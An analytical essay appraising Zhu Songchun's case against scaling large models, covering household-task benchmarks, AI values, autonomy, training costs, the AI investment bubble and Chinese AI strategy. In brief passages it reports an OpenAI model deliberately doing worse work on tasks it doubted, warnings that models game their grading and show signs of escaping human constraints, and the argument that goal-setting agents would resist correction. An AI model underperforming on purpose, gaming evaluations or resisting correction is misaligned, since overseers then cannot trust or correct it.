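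Zhenliang Zhang, Yuxi Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models to produce these scores, which they reported in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*. Each model received pictures of a simulated room and a list of the objects in it, and replied with commands such as "pick up the cup". The best models scored nearly 70 at choosing presents but about 23 at tidying rooms, and no model scored more than 5 at working out what unfamiliar buttons did.

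These results are good evidence that the models of 2025 were bad at housework. They are weaker evidence about goals, because most of the tasks came with instructions. Two of the six kinds of tidying task came without instructions, but the published table combines their results with the others. The researchers also gave the models no separate memory, and they assumed, without testing anyone, that people could do the tasks. In a different BIGAI ranking, which generates tasks to suit each new home, OpenAI's o3 scored 67.7 and the human baseline was only 74.7. The gap between people and large models therefore seems to depend heavily on the test.

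Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, takes the reasonable view in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* that standard environments and tests are useful for systems still in development, provided people treat them as tools to play with and not as definitive measures.

### Whether an intelligent agent has to set its own goals

Most definitions of AGI do not require a system to set its own goals. *Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do, and treats autonomy separately. This fits how people judge one another's intelligence. A civil servant who could solve any problem a minister brought her would count as highly intelligent, even if she never chose a problem herself.

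Peng and colleagues' argument that an agent needs its own motives to learn is better than their argument from definition. Nobody can write rules or collect training examples for everything that might happen in a home with small children, but an agent that explores of its own accord will keep running into unusual cases and learning from them. They cite experiments in which curious agents discovered skills they could later combine to solve harder problems.

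That is a good reason to build curiosity into an agent. But researchers usually create curiosity by writing a reward for it, such as one the agent gets whenever it reaches a situation it predicted badly. People have therefore chosen exploration as the goal, even though the agent picks what to explore. The same is true of Tongtong and the crooked picture, and of the worker in Zhu's Chinese phrase, who sees what needs doing in somebody else's shop.

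General intelligence probably requires an agent to break a broad aim into tasks that nobody listed. Large models working as agents already do this, though not always well. Epoch AI found that they had trouble identifying what mattered in open-ended research. But Zhu has not shown that the broad aim must be the agent's own. If an aim that people gave an agent counts as its own, a large model can have one too, through its training or instructions.

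### Whether large models lack values

Hannas and colleagues, who are otherwise wary of Zhu's programme, share his doubts here. They argue that "good" and "bad" are just words for a language model to predict, and that correcting bad answers one at a time doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next question. They cite a study that put the same ethical dilemmas to several models in different languages. The answers differed widely between models, and sometimes the same model's answer changed with the language.

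Developers have since tried to teach models reasons as well as answers. Anthropic has written what it calls a constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. A model trained directly on cases resembling a test of fictional dilemmas did better on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better, and its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

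Learning to give good advice changed what these models did themselves, which would be hard to explain if "good" were only a word to them. But Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), cautions that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His assessment covers far more than one set of experiments, so it should carry more weight in judging how dependable these values are.

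Models can also end up with preferences nobody meant to give them. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on tasks it had ethical doubts about.

Large models therefore do have values, though Zhu is right if he means that those values are not yet stable enough to rely on. He hopes to solve this by writing values as explicit functions that people can inspect. Chunhui Zhang and colleagues' household agent shows how hard that is. They started from ten basic human values identified by psychologists, then dropped universalism, which includes concern for everyone's welfare. They also merged caring for others with following rules, because nobody else lived in the simulated home. These choices were reasonable for the experiment, but if a baby started crying in that home, none of the agent's seven values would be specifically about other people. The agent would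 have to rely on its language model to classify looking after a baby as looking after the house.

### Whether autonomy would be safe

Zhu believes that values make AI safer as well as more intelligent. In remarks quoted by Hannas and colleagues, he distinguishes trust in a system's ability from trust in its values and says trust between people rests mainly on shared values. An agent that understood why scissors are dangerous would not need a separate rule for every sharp object. He told Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that developers should start by keeping agents in a "cage" and slowly allow them more abilities and a wider range of values, as driverless cars began on particular roads. He thinks an explicit cognitive architecture would make agents easier to control because people could see how they work.

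An agent with its own goals has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change them, so if its values are slightly wrong, the people who notice may not be able to correct it. Microsoft took the opposite approach from Zhu's in a draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

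The two positions are close in practice. Peng and colleagues, in Zhu's own paper, do not rely on built-in values alone. They write that safety also requires separate systems, independent of the agent, to constrain the tasks it sets itself. And Microsoft will have to train its models to put human control first, which is itself a value and could generalise as poorly as any other. The two sides differ mainly on the long-term goal. Zhu expects people to give agents more freedom once they have proved safe, while Microsoft's code puts human control first even when that means the model fails its task. Because value training is still unreliable, Microsoft's order of priorities is safer for now. But it offers little protection if the person in control has bad intentions, because the model then needs values that can make it refuse.

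Somebody also has to decide which values to build in. Peng and colleagues want AI to follow the values of human society rather than those of particular individuals or organisations, but they do not say who should speak for society. Hannas and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), point out that the Chinese government sponsors research on AI values partly so that advanced AI will serve the needs of the state. In their interpretation, an AI driven by Communist Party values would reinforce state ideology, perhaps permanently. The remarks they quote from Zhu are milder. He says that large models must understand human values before anyone can safely use them in areas that matter to the national economy and people's livelihoods. Still, his institute depends on state support, which would make it hard for him to build an agent whose values the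 state disliked. American companies do not have to serve a ruling party, but they choose their models' values largely by themselves. Anthropic, for example, wrote Claude's constitution.

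## The costs of scaling and Zhu's advice to China

Scaling could work and still be a bad use of money. Zhu thinks it is a particularly bad use of China's money because he believes the United States promotes it partly for its own advantage.

### What Zhu says about cost

Zhu argues that scaling is expensive, that much of the expense is wasted, and that a cheaper method would work as well. Someone can accept any one of these claims without accepting the others.

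Zhu made his most direct comments in July 2026, when he told 晓静 that training and running models costs more and more, that companies have to replace them quickly, and that revenue doesn't cover the investment. He added that computing power produces value only with the right architecture, clear tasks and real demand. Buying chips in bulk and building computing centres without these can therefore waste resources.

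The best-known statement of Zhu's view on data comes from a sponsored *Science* feature that BIGAI reprinted. According to the feature, he believes future general intelligence won't need vast datasets, but this is a paraphrase rather than a quotation. His main point about energy is still that a crow's brain runs on a fraction of a watt.

Nobody disputes that scaling is expensive. Training a model takes roughly

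C = 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is again the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the network makes its prediction, and about four more when the program works out how to adjust it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase N and D at about the same rate. A model ten times bigger therefore needs ten times as much text, and a hundred times as much computing power.

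The same paper showed that some of the expense was wasted. Hoffmann's group trained a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same computing budget as an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion. They gave the smaller model more than four times as much text, and it did better on most tests. Developers had been building models too big for their training data, and it took a more careful study of scaling to discover this.

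### What DeepSeek showed

On 11 January 2025 Zhu argued, in Yuan's paraphrase, that people who treat computing power as the only thing that matters neglect better algorithms and better data. Nine days later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. The *Science* feature called DeepSeek's breakthrough "a welcome development" for Zhu, but it quotes no comment from him on it.

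The feature put the cost of DeepSeek's model at under $6 million. That figure comes from the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the model underlying R1. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of chip time and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The total covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments.

Much of the saving came from the model's design, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. N in the formula is therefore 37 billion, and training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed eighteen times as many.

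DeepSeek's work therefore supports Zhu's view that algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, but not "small data", because the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The brain scientist Mu-ming Poo, who also thinks AI should learn more from biology, cited R1 when he told Liberation Daily that 2025 would be one of the most memorable years for Chinese science in decades. But R1 is still a large language model. DeepSeek had found a cheaper way to scale, and rivals with more chips could use the same methods to train even bigger models.

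The comparison with brains also changes once a model is in use. If each of DeepSeek's chips drew its maximum of 700 watts, the final run used about 1,950 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. A human brain running at 20 watts uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in thirty years, so the run used as much energy as some 370 brains do in that time. That is a lot for one learner, but not for a system that millions of people can consult. Answering their questions takes more energy, and the total grows with use. Even so, a method that uses less energy would do as well only if an agent could learn from little data and match large models across a wide range of work, and there is no evidence that Tongtong can.

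### The American story

Zhu told Yuan in January 2025 that the competition over general intelligence is also a struggle over who controls the narrative. By his account, the United States presents big data, computing power and chips as "insurmountable barriers" for other countries. As a result, he said, companies elsewhere lose confidence and invest cautiously, while the world's capital flows to America and pays for research that widens the gap.

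In his speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Zhu expanded this into a theory of the whole AI boom. He argued that American politics turned from globalisation to "America first" around 2016, and that the United States then needed a strategic anchor for its competition with China and settled on general intelligence. Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington now form what he calls a trio, drawing trillions of dollars from investors, including sovereign wealth funds and pension funds, into American data centres, power grids and chip production. He says Washington tolerates the resulting bubble because the infrastructure and talent will stay in America after it bursts, just as the fibre-optic cables did after the dotcom crash.

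Zhu said China helps spread the story. Organisers of important Chinese AI conferences invite American experts to repeat American ideas that have already reached China, and online commentators amplify them with sensational headlines.

Much of this fairly describes where the money went, but it is less convincing about why. Zhu quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said that the biggest risk in AI is letting competitors get ahead. This shows that Washington wants to win, but it would want that even without a bubble. Investors also had a simpler reason to buy shares in AI companies, which was that they expected to make money.

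The argument is also hard to reconcile with Zhu's complaint about waste. If America keeps useful infrastructure after a crash, investors will have lost money but the country may not have. But the comparison with fibre-optic cables probably overstates what will be left. Cables last for decades, while the short seller Jim Chanos points out that data centres constantly need repairs, replacements and upgrades. And in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman notes that most of the money spent on building American data centres goes on imports.

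The barriers are also real. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Zhu took this as proof that other countries can't rely on access to American AI, which is a reasonable conclusion even though the models were back by 1 July. Chips are the bigger problem. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that the Horinger data centre, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Zhu's argument would be stronger if he said that the barriers are real but that the Americans exaggerate them.

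### Whether there is a bubble

Zhu defines a bubble as paying too much, too early, for the future value of an immature technology. He told 晓静 that the signs are spending out of proportion to returns, products that don't solve real problems and business models that can't last. Others agree with him. 杨 (2026) predicted in *杨燕青：万亿AGI泡沫出清不可避免* ("The clearing of the trillion-scale AGI bubble is inevitable") that the boom would run into physical limits. The economist Servaas Storm argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* that society as well as investors will suffer when the bubble bursts.

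By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total includes leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI, so it overstates their immediate spending on AI. But AI spending has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

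The returns are harder to find. Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Chanos calculates that the big cloud companies' return on each new dollar of investment peaked in 2024, and that if it keeps falling at the same rate, by mid-2027 it will be lower than the cost of raising the money. He profits when share prices fall, which gives him a reason to be pessimistic, but his forecast is easy to check.

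Investors have been more optimistic. Anthropic sold its first shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, and the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that they rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below $83 within a week, but *Fortune* reported that by 4 December they were about 45% above that price. This counts against predictions that the flotation would burst the bubble, but a bubble would also produce a high share price, since buyers may be wrong about how much Anthropic will earn.

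The low productivity figures are also inconclusive, because companies usually take years to reorganise around a new technology. So there is good evidence that investment has exceeded returns so far, but little evidence about whether the eventual returns will justify it.

Zhu goes further when he says that the turbulence in technology shares in 2026 confirmed his January 2025 doubts about big data, big computing power and large models. Share prices can't confirm those doubts. Investors in the dotcom boom lost fortunes on a technology that worked, as Zhu's own comparison implies, and neither a crash nor a lasting boom in AI shares would show whether large models can lead to AGI.

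### The three claims Zhu calls marketing

In the Shanghai speech Zhu named three technical misjudgements that companies had packaged to attract investment. Two of them were that large models already are AGI, or are a few steps from it, and that scaling will bring AGI. He said, correctly, that more and more people now admit that scale alone won't be enough. But spending has kept rising, which suggests that investors weren't relying on the scaling claim as much as he thinks. They can also bet on better training methods, or on models that write software and never become general.

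The remaining claim is that AI may wipe out humanity. Zhu said such warnings are to a considerable extent marketing by some start-ups, because a company that describes its technology as powerful and dangerous attracts capital. His example was Anthropic, which withheld a model it called too dangerous for the public and then prepared to sell shares. He said the industry calls this tactic "Oppenheimer-style marketing". He added that he was not calling safety and regulation unimportant, but objected to exaggerating the problem into a matter of human extinction.

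Companies do have this incentive, so outsiders should check what they say about their own models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on an earlier version of the model. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This suggests the danger was partly real, regardless of any effect on Anthropic's valuation.

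The incentive also doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell give the same warning. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The Party has no reason to want Anthropic's share price to rise. Zhu can hardly attribute this warning to Silicon Valley, since it comes from the ruling party of a state he helps advise.

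The same month, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported that he worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is close to Zhu's own complaint that large models have no reliable values, but the two men differ over what such models will be able to do. Unreliable values are a smaller problem if Zhu is right that the models can't become generally intelligent, but if he is wrong, his criticism of their values is a reason to take the warnings seriously. His dismissal of extinction risk therefore rests mostly on his technical argument, which the progress of 2026 has weakened.

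### What Zhu wants China to do

Zhu summarises his advice in the phrase "you do you, and I'll do me" (你打你的、我打我的), which Mao Zedong used for the strategy of fighting on one's own terms instead of the enemy's. In the interviews with Yuan and 晓静, it comes down to the following:

- **Stop duplicating models.** In 2023 so many Chinese companies rushed to build their own that people spoke of a "hundred-model battle". Zhu thinks that most of them launched imitations to grab a share of the market, and wasted resources without a real advance.
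- **Back several routes to general intelligence**, and in particular agents that work by "small data, big tasks" and have values of their own.
- **Fund research that takes five or ten years.** Investors prefer projects that they can package and sell quickly, and Zhu wants China to change how it evaluates and rewards scientists.
- **Build domestic chips and software.** He calls these essential, but says that China shouldn't blame all its problems on a shortage of chips.

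Some of this advice is hard to reconcile. Zhu asks for several routes, but also tells China to make sure its research direction is correct, by which he means his own. In Yuan's paraphrase, he also counts China's large population as an advantage because it supplies massive amounts of data for training models, which is an odd advantage to cite if future AI will rely on small data.

His advice about duplication is sensible in hindsight, but it would have been hard to follow at the time. Competition wastes money on companies that fail, though in a new field nobody knows in advance which ones those will be. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which went on to build some of China's best models, were both founded in 2023, during the rush he criticises. An official trying to prevent duplication that year might well have stopped them.

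### Who agrees with him

Hannas and colleagues collected statements from leading Chinese scientists and found that many share Zhu's doubt that large models are enough. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, complained that large models use too much data and computing power, reason weakly and can't detect their own errors. Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, endorsed the view that the current route won't produce real intelligence, however ChatGPT develops.

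Most of the others take a less radical view than Zhu, who thinks large models are a dead end. They want to add to the models instead of replacing them. Huang Tiejun, a former director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects scaling laws to continue but thinks general intelligence also needs bodies, senses and ideas drawn from how the brain works. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, wants to combine large models with knowledge of how the physical world works.

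Hannas and colleagues also looked for these doubts in the research literature. They reviewed 63 papers and listed 24 that address problems keeping large models from general intelligence. But several of the 24 are about improving large models, for instance by adapting them more efficiently to new tasks. These papers show that Chinese researchers, like their American colleagues, know the models' weaknesses, but not that they want to abandon the models.

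The government had already adopted much of what Zhu recommends. In May 2023 Beijing's city government published a plan with five items on general intelligence. Four dealt with large models, and the fifth called for new paths, including robots and brain-inspired systems. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that China must explore general intelligence in multiple ways. A month later Beijing's Haidian district, home to more than 90 companies developing large models, announced a three-year plan for AI with physical bodies. Official policy supports both routes, so Zhu's disagreement is about how much attention and money each should get.

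Hannas and colleagues think the United States has more to worry about. They warn that its companies have created a "monoculture" and recommend that Washington fund alternatives as well, which is very close to Zhu's advice to Beijing.

### The reply from China's developers

Tang Jie, who founded the large-model company Zhipu, accepts part of Zhu's argument. Hannas and colleagues quote him as saying that the scaling law "still has a long way to go" but doesn't guarantee general intelligence by itself. In July 2026 he told his staff about a research programme that TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) describes as the company's next push towards AGI. Its aims are long tasks, teams of agents that run themselves, models that train themselves, and safety.

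These aims resemble Zhu's demand for agents that can work without constant instructions, but Tang wants to reach them by improving large models. According to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) ("The Chinese company most like Anthropic has three mountains to move"), he expects a model to receive a goal, break it into steps, use tools and keep working for hours or weeks. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November Tang was calling self-improving AI a critical path to AGI, while warning that it would create new risks for human oversight.

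Moonshot, the company led by Yang Zhilin, has also combined size with new methods. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), its researchers reported a way of adjusting a network's parameters that reaches the same loss with about half the usual computing power. Moonshot treated this efficiency as a reason to keep building larger models. Kimi K3, released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, called it the largest open model in the world.

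The results favour the developers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the company's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public on 3 December 2026. The best American model that anyone can download was about six months behind. The gap may be wider in practice, since benchmarks miss some differences in quality and the leading American companies have stronger models they haven't released. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Even so, following the American route has brought China close to the best models with far fewer chips, and no Chinese alternative has produced anything comparable.

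Zhu could reply that being only three months behind means little if scaling is the wrong approach. That is a good reason for China to keep pursuing other approaches, which costs relatively little. In July 2026 Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion, about $4 billion, in a single share sale, and planned to spend it all by the end of 2027. The sum is roughly ten times what people close to Zhu say he received for research in five years.
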